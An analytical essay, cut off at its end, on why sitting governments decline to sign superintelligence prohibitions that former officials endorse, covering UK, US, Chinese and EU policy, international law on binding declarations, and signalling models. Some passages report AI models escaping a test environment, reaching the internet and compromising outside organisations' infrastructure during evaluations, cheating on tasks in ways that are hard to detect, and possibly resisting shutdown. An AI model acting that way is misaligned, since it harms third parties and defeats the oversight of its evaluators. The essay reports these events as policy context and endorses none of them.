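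On 12 November, the day before the scheduled second reading, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a joint statement with Norway, one of the two countries behind the Call for Control. In the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the ministers "committed to explore" working together on computing infrastructure, military AI, security testing and international governance. They would share knowledge about the risks of advanced systems and look for chances to develop AI-enabled defence capabilities together. By its own terms, the statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

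Burnham went much further in describing the danger on 30 November, and few of the former officials' statements are more alarming than what he said. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that AI had reached a "tipping point". He also cited a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

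Burnham proposed four guardrails. As 10 Downing Street described them, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails at its November 2027 summit.

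A conditional prohibition would need some of this. The ability to step in corresponds to the Statement's safety condition. It is also close to the reverse of Sobel's definition, since nobody can reliably intervene in a system that can subvert the authorities. The Statement leaves open who would certify that the safety condition has been met, and the independent experts are the start of an answer. Enforcing a ban would also require the disclosure that Burnham asks of developers.

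The guardrail on public confidence resembles the Statement's demand for public buy-in, but it gives the public no veto. In Burnham's version, governments and companies are supposed to build this confidence, and he does not say what happens if they fail.

The same is true of the other three. Downing Street did not require developers to stop if they cannot meet a guardrail, and Burnham did not propose to forbid or limit recursive self-improvement, although he had just identified it as the tipping point. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them his institute's help with testing. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, meanwhile, would legally require operators of essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for cutting corners. The British government was thus prepared to impose legal duties on the possible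 victims of an AI-enabled attack, but only made requests of the developers. An international compact might eventually contain binding duties, but its target date is almost a year after the deadline in the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration rejected international control of AI. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", Global News reported. A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the speed of progress was no reason to halt AI development or constrain it with new global governance structures, according to Reporter.gr. Earlier that month, Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

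The administration did accept some forms of oversight and diplomacy. In June Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. In September American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns, and the Treasury secretary joined the Paris meeting in November. The American counterpart to Britain's institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has about an eighth of the British budget, based on Associated Press figures. The center's name suggests that the government expects to develop superintelligence to some standard, which is hard to reconcile with a ban.

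The opposite proposal came from Congress the day after Trump's speech. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and reviews in place. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that the bill defines superintelligence as systems that surpass humans in most cognitive domains, or that are capable of threatening or displacing the federal government. The definition combines a test of ability, like the Statement's, with a test of danger to the state, like Sobel's, and a system would need to meet only one of them.

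This ban is stricter in one way than the conditional prohibition that Robinson and Mullen signed, because Congress would have to pass another law to lift it. The bill provides for prison sentences for individuals and what it calls a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also commit the US to seeking international agreements and using measures such as export controls against the development of superintelligence abroad.

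The temporary pause would probably have the larger immediate effect. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). Outside researchers generally estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, exceeded that figure. This gives some support to the complaint in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Supporters could reply that a pause is meant to affect current models, because developers would build any superintelligence by improving on them.

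Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were in committee in November. According to Landes, Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections. One Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, called for the pause, the regulator and the permanent ban. A new majority could give the bill a hearing, but Trump could still veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

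China's position is closer to the Call for Control than its absence from the list suggests. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping presented in October 2023, the Chinese government urged developers to keep AI under human control at all times and supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. It also objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. None of this amounts to a prohibition on superintelligence, but it means the Call's wording on human control is unlikely to have kept China from signing.

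### A serving official without a state

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came closer to a prohibition than any of these governments. According to Brakel, in September 2026 he urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers work out how to make it safe. His request is structured like a conditional prohibition, but it is weaker than the Statement because he called for limits and pressure on companies, not a ban.

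Türk holds the office that Robinson left long before she signed the prohibition on superintelligence, and he made his demand while in office. So neither the job title nor being in office rules out such a call. However, Türk governs no state and would not have to put the limit into law. His is only one case, but it fits a divide that applies only to people who run governments.

### What governments already forbid

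Governments are willing to prohibit AI when the prohibition is narrow. The EU's AI Act, which European ministers and the European Parliament adopted in 2024, has banned a list of practices since February 2025. They include:

- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm to people;
- harmful manipulation, and the exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of their personality;
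- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The September launch list included the Commission and eight EU member states, so nearly half of the countries backing the Call for Control already had binding AI prohibitions at home.

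These bans generally apply to selling an AI system or using it for a forbidden purpose, so a laboratory may still build a more capable model. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Sanders–Casar bill uses the same threshold but would require development to pause once a model passes it.

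An understanding between the United States and China is narrower still. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding covers only that decision, which both militaries had good reason to keep for themselves. It includes no verification and does not require any company to give up a product. Gizmodo doubted whether the American commitment had survived the change of president.

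Sitting ministers have gone further on autonomous weapons, alongside former leaders. In September 2026, six governments cosponsored a forum in New York with The Elders, the Future of Life Institute and others. According to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials there called on states to open negotiations that November on a legally binding instrument covering these weapons. Ministers will therefore support a treaty that restricts AI, at least when it concerns a defined kind of weapon.

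The table compares the main verbs and obligations of these texts. Only the Statement and the two bills would directly stop a company from developing superintelligence, and neither bill had become law.

| Text | Main verb | Obligation | When a developer would have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibit | None yet; governments would have to legislate | Before developing superintelligence, until scientists and the public are satisfied |
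| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Reach an agreement | None yet; states would negotiate enforceable limits by the end of 2026 | On crossing a line that states have yet to choose |
| Call for Control | Call for, coordinate, explore | None in law; companies should test before release | No stopping rule; states would convene at undefined thresholds |
| Paris Call | Commit | Promises of evaluation, disclosure and a means of interruption | No stopping rule reported |
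| UK–Norway statement | Explore, exchange | Expressly none | Never |
| Burnham's guardrails | Call for, ask | None until states agree a compact | No stopping rule |
| Sobel bill (not law) | Prohibit | Binding in the UK if passed | Before developing a system able to subvert the authorities |
| Sanders–Casar bill (not law) | Ban, pause | Binding in the US if passed, with prison sentences | Above 10^25 operations until reviews exist; permanently for superintelligence |
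| EU AI Act | Prohibit | Binding, with fines | On selling or using AI for a banned practice |
| US–China nuclear understanding | Affirm | None in law | Never; it concerns military command |

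## Why does a signature cost a sitting government more?

A former president who signs a prohibition statement speaks only for herself, while a sitting one speaks for a state, which may then have to define the ban, enforce it and explain it to allies. These practical burdens and dependence on the United States probably account for more of the refusals than international law does. Collective responsibility explains why ministers stay silent, but not why prime ministers refuse. Most of the evidence comes from Britain, where ministers have had to respond in public to a specific proposal.

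### Can a signature bind the state?

Sitting leaders have a legal reason to be careful. In 1974 the French president and his ministers said several times that France's atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific would end with that summer's series. New Zealand had already taken France to court to stop the tests, and France did not appear. The International Court of Justice (1974) ruled by nine votes to six that New Zealand's claim no longer had any object, because France's announcements alone had legally obliged it to stop. *Word Made Law* (1975) noted that the judgment in Australia's parallel case was essentially identical.

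The Court reasoned that a public declaration binds a state if the state intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the declaration, replies to it or gives anything in return. Its form does not matter, so a remark at a press conference can count as much as a letter. The judges read the French statements as a whole and gave most weight to the president's, since a head of state's public statements in international relations are acts of the state. They also held that France had not kept an unspoken right to change its mind at will.

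New Zealand did not think it had received such a promise. An early French note had said that the tests would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events", which New Zealand read as an escape clause. On 1 November its prime minister, W. E. Rowling, said that nothing from the French government amounted to an assurance. Seven weeks later the Court found that France had given one. A cautious legal adviser might well remember that a leader's words committed a state even though the country that wanted the promise did not believe it had one.

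The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body that works on codifying international law, set out the doctrine in ten Guiding Principles. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their office. Other ministers, who could include an AI minister, may have authority to bind it in their own field. Former officials have no such power, so Robinson's signature could not commit Ireland to anything. Several statements can also together create an obligation that none would have created alone, and a state that has bound itself cannot withdraw arbitrarily.

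Alfred P. Rubin, of the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, expected political leaders to consult the Court's rule whenever they considered declaring a future policy, and perhaps their lawyers do. But the rule is easy to avoid, because an obligation arises only from clear and specific terms, and any doubt about its scope favours the narrower reading. The Commission cites two cases from 1986 in which the Court found no undertaking in the declarations before it. A complaining state would also need a court with jurisdiction.

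The Statement on Superintelligence would almost certainly fail this test. A prime minister who signed it would be calling for a prohibition, with no date attached, without promising that her own government would enact one. She could also add a sentence denying any legal effect, as Britain and Norway did in their joint statement. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers, whose words can bind a state, signed the Call for Control, and its wording exposed them to hardly any legal risk.

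A narrow red line carries more legal risk than a vague call for a superintelligence ban. A court might treat "We will never let AI decide to launch our nuclear weapons" as binding because it is clear, specific and about the state's own conduct. Yet Biden and Xi affirmed something very close to that in 2024, while governments have generally avoided endorsing a superintelligence ban. This suggests that fear of legal obligation is not the main obstacle.

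The promise also required little of France, which kept its nuclear weapons and gave up only a method of testing it no longer needed. Its foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that French technology had advanced far enough for the programme to continue underground.

### Ministers and the leader who sets the policy

Collective responsibility is enough to explain why a serving junior minister doesn't sign a petition for a ban that the government opposes. Every minister's silence may therefore reflect a single decision by the prime minister. If Burnham had backed the ban, the same rule would have required all of them to support it in public, including any who thought it foolish.

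Ministers are supposed to keep their disagreements private. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan about the government's approach to AI regulation. In his reply, Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before, though he had set out the government's approach in an article in *The Times*. A minister who privately wanted a ban would have to argue for it in such a letter, which outsiders would normally never see.

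The rule does not stop a prime minister from speaking out, because he sets the policy that the other ministers must defend. Burnham told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He has since created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. He still needs his colleagues' support, and pursuing a ban with a divided Cabinet could do him serious political damage. But he would not have had to resign for backing Sobel's bill. An American president is freer still, since he can dismiss his cabinet members at will, and Trump has rejected international control of AI outright. So the rule does not explain why leaders themselves refuse, and their refusals matter most.

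### Making a ban work

A former president can sign a statement calling for a prohibition and leave others to define what is banned, but a government that adopts the ban has to write that definition, find out who is breaking the ban and take the blame when it fails. The British and American bills already define superintelligence differently, and under either bill someone would have to determine what a system could do before it had done it.

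Testing can itself cause harm. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber evaluations and found that some of its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations' infrastructure. Mondaq attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. A regulator applying Sobel's definition would have to run similar tests for an ability to get around the authorities. Those tests could also fail to reveal the forbidden ability, leading the regulator to certify the system as legal. Research by Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that as models become more capable, their ways of cheating on tasks could become harder to detect.

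Burnham's appearance before the Liaison Committee on 30 November shows what answering for failure involves. Before he reached his four guardrails, he had to account for a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits and state pensions. The government had taken some services offline, and he had ordered an investigation into the cause, a review of the lessons for other departments and another of cyber defences across government. He had never promised that such an attack would not happen, but he still had to answer for it. If he had promised that nobody would build superintelligence, MPs would have held him to that as well, in hearings that Santos and Robinson do not face.

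Even the milder policy is expensive. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Most of that spending might have been necessary under a ban too, so it doesn't indicate what a ban would cost.

However, governments often legislate with contested definitions and refine them later. Burnham's principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" is no easier to define than superintelligence. He could announce it anyway because no developer has to stop when it is breached, so nobody has to decide exactly what counts as a breach. A vague definition becomes a problem only when a company's right to continue depends on it. The difficulty of carrying out a ban is therefore a good reason not to enact one, but a weaker reason not to sign a call for one. A prime minister could ask for negotiations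 and leave the definition to the negotiators, as the Global Call for AI Red Lines does.

Narayan suggested that Britain had no need to legislate, and he did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he claimed at the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026 that Britain had, in effect, already banned superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

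John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, says that overstates the law. Training a model on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owners. A developer that paid for licences or used its own material could train a system, however dangerous, without breaking copyright law. British copyright law may not help much against training abroad either. Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image model on its pictures, after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK.

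But if Narayan was right, a formal ban would forbid something already illegal and physically impossible in Britain, and the country would lose almost nothing by adding it. His argument is a reason to think a ban unnecessary, not harmful. If a ban would still harm Britain, most of the harm must come from abroad.

### Rivals and allies

The Cabinet Office rejected the emergency kill switch on 11 September 2026, arguing that models blocked in Britain could still be "developed or misused elsewhere". Lord Clement-Jones, who had signed the Global Call, proposed the switch, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). Officials added that they were exploring further targeted measures, which would have to be proportionate.

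The argument is stronger against a national ban than against the emergency power it was meant to answer. If a model running in a British data centre were attacking hospitals, shutting it down could help even if copies were running elsewhere. Mondaq sided with the government, arguing that a kill switch can be effective only with international agreement on when and how to use it. A ban on superintelligence is meant to stop anyone from building a system that could escape control, and a system built in California could harm people in Britain. A country that stopped alone would give up whatever it hoped to gain from superintelligence and remain nearly as exposed as before.

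Washington and Beijing have a similar problem on a larger scale. The Associated Press reported that Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top national and economic security priority. Suppose each government ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as continuing while its rival stops, both stopping, both continuing, and stopping alone. They are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

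That ranking assumes that a government would benefit from winning. A government that expected superintelligence to escape everyone's control, including its builder's, would not want to continue while its rival stopped. It would most want both to stop, and would stop if it trusted its rival to do the same. A government's willingness to stop therefore depends largely on whether its leaders see superintelligence mainly as a weapon they might get first or as an accident that would harm both sides. Trump talks of a race, but Burnham talks of losing control, and that concern should make him more open to a joint ban than he has been.

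Dependence on the United States may be holding Burnham back. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that the White House had barred the UK from the latest models of major American firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and reversed the decision after Narayan lobbied against it. In September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic withheld its newest model from the AI Security Institute and gave it only to vetted American organisations. Burnham's whole approach relies on independent testing, which the institute cannot do without access to the models. He therefore has good reason not to antagonise Washington or the companies by calling for a ban on what they are trying to build, whereas Robinson and Mullen have no testing institute to protect. These reports give no sign that Washington threatened to cut off access over a ban, so his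 motive is inferred from Britain's position.

Governments may also fear losing investment, though this is harder to document. Burnham told MPs that AI would bring huge gains over the next decade in areas such as health research and productivity. A ban limited to superintelligence would still allow many uses of AI in those areas, but a company deciding where to build a data centre might see it as a warning of stricter rules.

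Endorsing a ban could also weaken Britain's position as host of the G20 in 2027. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister described a "convening role" and adopted Trump's word "guardrails" so that everyone would be "talking the same language". If he had already endorsed a ban, he would begin the talks opposed to Trump, whose agreement any effective compact needs. In a letter to Byrne, Narayan likewise kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and a signature would narrow that range. On the other hand, asking for a ban first would have given Burnham more to concede, because he could then have settled for guardrails.

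Supporters of a ban reply that no country has to stop alone. Stan reported that the letter to Burnham proposed "a coalition of the willing". In the version that best answers the government's worry, Britain would promise to prohibit superintelligence once the United States and China did the same, under inspection, so it would lose nothing while they kept developing it. The International Law Commission's principles allow this because they take account of any withdrawal terms in the declaration itself. Britain could state that its promise lapses if another party breaks the agreement.

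But the main texts contain no such clause. The Statement on Superintelligence would lift the prohibition when scientists and the public are satisfied, whatever rival countries are doing. Sobel's bill would impose a ban in Britain and seek international agreement, but the ban would not depend on that agreement. A coalition of the willing might also leave out the two countries that matter most. Even a reciprocal promise would be hard to verify, since each side would need to know that the other had no secret project.

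Even so, a government that mainly feared stopping alone should find a reciprocal promise attractive, yet the international compact Burnham has put forward does not include one. His ministers have also not consistently argued that domestic measures are pointless while other countries carry on. In October a journalist asked Narayan whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States. He called government-level measures "an important part of the toolkit" and said Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it. The fear of rivals is probably sincere, but some of the refusal must come from relations with Washington, the burden of carrying out a ban or doubt that a ban is right.

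### The same belief, two decisions

Two people who agree about everything else can make different decisions about signing if one has more to lose. Suppose a former prime minister and a sitting one both think there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would end in catastrophe, and each values her signature's benefit to the cause at 10 units. The numbers below are invented, and each expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.

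| Possible cost | Former leader | Sitting leader |
|---|---|---|
| Time and criticism | 1 | 1 |
| Having to write and enforce a law | 0 | 50% × 8 = 4 |
| Quarrel with a major ally | 0 | 30% × 20 = 6 |
| Public failure to deliver | 0 | 20% × 15 = 3 |
| Total expected cost | 1 | 14 |
| Benefit minus cost | +9 | −4 |

The former leader and the sitting leader agree about the danger, but only the former leader signs. Their different choices don't make either of them a coward or a hypocrite.

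The result depends heavily on treating the two signatures as equally useful. A sitting prime minister can introduce legislation and instruct diplomats, so her signature would probably do far more for the cause. In this example, it would only have to do more than 1.4 times as much good as her predecessor's for her to sign. If it did ten times as much good, costs of this size would not stop her, and her refusal would suggest that she wants the ban less or doubts that it would work. The cost explanation could still hold, most likely because usefulness and cost rise together. Her signature commits her government, which makes it both more useful and more costly.

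If a reciprocal promise halved the probability of each of her three additional losses, her expected loss would fall from 14 to 7.5. She would then sign if this weaker promise still did more than 7.5 units of good.

Observers see only the signatures and must infer from them what each leader believes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models cheap talk, in which an informed person sends a free message to someone who then decides what to do. The message can be informative only to the extent that the two want similar things.

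In a standard example, adapted to this subject, the true danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The government wants its response to match the danger, while the former leader wants the response to be 0.1 higher. The government knows this gives him an incentive to exaggerate, so it cannot trust a precise figure from him. He can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If he wanted a response 0.25 or more above the government's preferred level, nothing he said would be informative. A signature that has no consequences for the signer can therefore still be informative when the audience shares the signer's aims. The public may learn more from a retired admiral it trusts to weigh security soberly than from a lifelong campaigner.

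Costly signals can convey information even when the two sides want different things. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1997), distinguishes two ways for leaders to send them. Leaders can sink costs by doing something costly up front, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. A prime minister who signed a prohibition statement would be tying her hands. A former official usually has no voters left to punish him and no policy to abandon, so his signature neither sinks costs nor ties his hands.

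Now suppose half of all leaders are convinced and value their signature at 10 units, while the other half are lukewarm and value it at 3. A former leader loses 1 unit by signing, so both groups sign. A former leader's signature therefore shows that she isn't indifferent, but there is still only a 50 percent chance that she is convinced. The easier it is to sign, the less a signature distinguishes people who would make sacrifices for a ban from people who merely like the idea.

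In this example, a sitting leader's refusal to sign is just as uninformative about whether she is convinced or lukewarm, because neither kind of leader signs at a cost of 14. The reciprocal promise, at a cost of 7.5, would distinguish them, because only convinced leaders would make it.

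## What changes when an official leaves office?

Leaving office removes most of the drawbacks of signing, but it can also change what a person believes, wants to be remembered for or does for a living. Most of the former officials on the AI statements left government before superintelligence was a policy question, so their silence in office doesn't show that their positions kept them from speaking. They most likely formed their views later. Two British ministers who left more recently, Philip Hunt and Darren Jones, are better tests. Both spoke out within a year of leaving, but Hunt argued largely from evidence that appeared after he left, and Jones did not ask for a ban.

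### Four explanations

Some officials may have held the belief in office but been free to voice it only after leaving. If so, we would expect them to speak up soon after they left, and memos, diaries or colleagues to confirm that they already held it. Others may have formed the belief later. We would then expect them to speak up in response to news about AI, regardless of when they left, and people who never held office to change their minds at about the same time.

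Concern for legacy should be strongest late in a career and draw people to causes close to the work they are known for. It should also affect leaders still in power, especially in a final term. Former officials' new interests should be reflected in where they work, so those who join a campaign group should be more likely to sign, and those who join an AI company less likely.

The four overlap in practice. For example, a retired minister may change her mind because she has more time to read, and a campaign group may then hire her because she already agrees with it.

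### When the signatories held office

The table gives dates for six prominent signatories. The last column shows the time from the end of each person's latest listed post to the month their first AI prohibition statement appeared.

| Signatory | Senior posts | Time until the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Robinson | President of Ireland, 1990–1997; UN human rights chief, 1997–2002 | 23 years |
| Mike Mullen | Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2007–2011 | 14 years |
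| Enrico Letta | Prime minister of Italy, April 2013 – February 2014 | 11½ years |
| Juan Manuel Santos | President of Colombia, 2010–2018 | 7 years |
| Francisco Sagasti | President of Peru, November 2020 – July 2021 | 4 years |
| Susan Rice | US national security adviser, 2013–2017; White House domestic policy adviser, January 2021 – May 2023 | 2 years 5 months |

Philosophers had written about superintelligence for decades, but few governments discussed it in public before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then five of the six had left the posts in the table. They are very unlikely to have been hiding a view about a prohibition while in office, because almost nobody had proposed one to them.

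Rice is the exception. Castanet identified her by her job under Barack Obama, which ended in January 2017, but she returned to the White House under Joe Biden and stayed until 26 May 2023. Two days before she left, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed "existential threats" from AI with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Four days after she left, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. She was in office for the first months of the debate and could have kept a worry to herself. The Statement on Superintelligence did not exist for her to sign until almost two and a half years after she left, but if only the job had held her back, she could have spoken sooner.

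Former officials sometimes return to politics. Rice went back to the White House four years after leaving it, and Letta returned to lead Italy's Democratic Party from 2021 to 2023. A former official who hopes for another post still has something to lose by signing.

Des Browne has given the clearest account of a belief formed after leaving office. He was Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008 and signed the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025, while sitting in parliament. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, he wrote that for much of his career in government he had considered nuclear war the most dangerous threat to humanity. He now considers superintelligence a threat on the same scale. He argues that superintelligent AI could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down,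 none of which a nuclear weapon can do.

Browne goes further than the Statement he signed. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. He published this proposal as he retired from the House of Lords, but he had signed the Statement the year before, while he still had his seat and 17 years after his ministerial career ended. The launch of the Statement explains the date of his signature better than either departure does.

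### Two ministers who left recently

Hunt, a Labour peer, has been a minister under Tony Blair, Gordon Brown and Keir Starmer. He held his latest post, as minister of state for energy security, from 9 July 2024 to 22 May 2025, according to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Lord Hunt of Kings Heath OBE*. In that post he dealt with AI as a consumer of electricity. In January 2025 he told Parliament that his department had hired a research company to analyse AI's future energy demand (Hunt, 2025, *Energy*). Two months later he said the government was taking steps to secure enough power for AI (Hunt, 2025, *Data Centres and Electric Vehicles*). Ministers write such answers on behalf of their departments, so they reveal little about his views on superintelligence.

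Eight months after leaving office, Hunt opened a House of Lords debate by asking what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he said he was "no Luddite" and congratulated ministers on bringing AI experts into Whitehall before he turned to the risks. In February, he made the case again in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, written for policymakers meeting at an AI summit in New Delhi. He argued that Britain had helped negotiate treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and landmines, and could lead on a moratorium too.

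Nearly all the AI evidence Hunt used appeared after he left office. He cited an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published that week, and a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Davos the week before that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Hunt also cited a December 2025 report in which the AI Security Institute warned of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in a worst case. The dates fit a belief he formed later better than one he suppressed as a minister, but they don't prove that he changed his mind, because people also use recent news to support old opinions.

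Hunt had also given up office over a conviction before, when he resigned as a health minister in March 2003 over the invasion of Iraq. If he had been firmly convinced in 2024 that governments must stop superintelligence, he might have done something similar. The comparison is limited, because the government was about to invade a country in 2003, whereas in 2024 no decision about a moratorium was pending for an energy minister to resign over.

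Leaving office also made Hunt easier for campaigners to reach. ControlAI focused on backbenchers, and Hunt thanked the group for its support in the debate. A minister who returns to the backbenches may form new views partly because different people now ask to meet him.

Jones was closer to the centre of government. He joined it in July 2024, became chief secretary to the prime minister in September 2025, and left on 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham's government replaced Starmer's. As a minister he talked about AI mainly as a tool. In January 2026 he spoke about building a "new digital state" (*Move fast. Fix things*). The same week, an opposition MP asked whether he planned to replace civil servants with AI, and he replied that he was first trying to "put in place computers that work" (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026).

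On a BBC programme in May 2026, Jones said that Parliament legislated too slowly for the technology, reports Meakin-Durrant in *Westminster ‘must get better at governing for a world with AI’*. But he also wanted Britain to make a "big bet" on new technologies, and he thought he could regulate in a "pro-innovation" way. A month earlier, the technology secretary had called a pause in AI development "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. Collective responsibility bound Jones to support that position in public, whatever he thought of it.

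About seven weeks after leaving the government, Jones wrote to Burnham, António Guterres and the head of the OECD. His letter followed warnings from two Anthropic safety researchers. Evan Hubinger had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Jacob Coxon had resigned, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that Jones asked for a treaty "for the regulated and safe development of superintelligence" and added that he did not mean "a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour".

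The letter calls for regulating superintelligence, which assumes that somebody will build it. Mondaq's reference to "unsafe development" makes the letter sound closer to a prohibition than it was. Alex Sobel had introduced a bill for a British prohibition shortly before, so Jones could have endorsed that but asked for regulation instead.

The timing fits the freedom explanation well, since Jones no longer had to defend government policy. But the same weeks brought a run of alarming news, including the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July, the month he left. That news might also have changed the mind of a minister still in office. Private letters between ministers could settle the matter, but British government papers normally become public only after 20 years.

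Jones also had more to lose than Hunt or Browne. He was 39, was an MP for the governing party and could reasonably hope to be a minister again. That may be why his letter was milder than their proposals, although he may also have disagreed with them. Concern for his legacy is a poor explanation at his age, but it is quite plausible that he wanted to stay visible after losing his cabinet seat.

### Former ministers who disagree

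Hunt's debate allows a small comparison between former ministers and peers who had never been ministers. Ten peers spoke before the government replied, four of them former ministers. Hunt and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, wanted Britain to seek an international halt. Pauline Neville-Jones, a former security minister, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but thought it impossible in the short term because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president. Nick Markham, a former health minister, opposed a one-sided moratorium because North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first.

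Half of the four former ministers backed a halt, as did half of the other six speakers. Of those six, Paul Strasburger, Tim Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Hereford supported a prohibition or moratorium. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer, considered one unenforceable, and Narendra Patel, a doctor, said moratoriums would not work. Wilf Stevenson did not want the government to suppress superintelligence at all. Ten people who volunteered to speak are far too few to establish that ministerial experience makes no difference, but leaving office does not turn everyone into a supporter of prohibition.

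Ministers can admit fear while in office. In December 2026 an interviewer asked Kanishka Narayan, the serving AI minister, about the possibility of human extinction. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, as quoted in Lynch's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. He added that in the long run Britain could reduce the risks only by building the technology itself. That week Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham to "lead the charge for a global pause on superintelligent AI". Davey was energy secretary until 2015 and has led an opposition party since 2020.

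If Narayan meant what he said, he shares the former officials' fear but draws a different conclusion from it. He doesn't fit the theory that ministers privately believe in the danger but keep quiet about it while in office. A narrower version of the theory could still be right, in which holding office deters ministers from supporting a prohibition but not from acknowledging the danger.

### Entering government after calling for restraint

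Someone who signed a prohibition statement, became a minister and then dropped the subject would be an even more informative case, because the job would be the most obvious cause of the change. No clear example has emerged, but two people come fairly close.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, argued in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 that the world must slow down the race to "God-like AI". Two months later, the British government made him chair of its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. The taskforce tested models but had no power to slow their development. Hogarth was never a minister, and he made this argument in an essay rather than a signed statement. Still, his appointment suggests that publicly calling for restraint doesn't always keep someone out of a government post, at least when the post is about safety.

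Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in March 2023 and worked for the Trump administration for about four months in 2025. He is not known to have pressed for a pause while in government. But he also founded an AI company, xAI, in 2023, so his business interests could explain his silence at least as well as his government role.

ControlAI's list of British supporters may eventually provide a proper test of whether office changes what people are willing to say, because prime ministers choose ministers from Parliament. If several supporters became ministers and dropped the cause while comparable backbenchers kept supporting it, that would be good evidence that it does.

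### What politicians do in a final term

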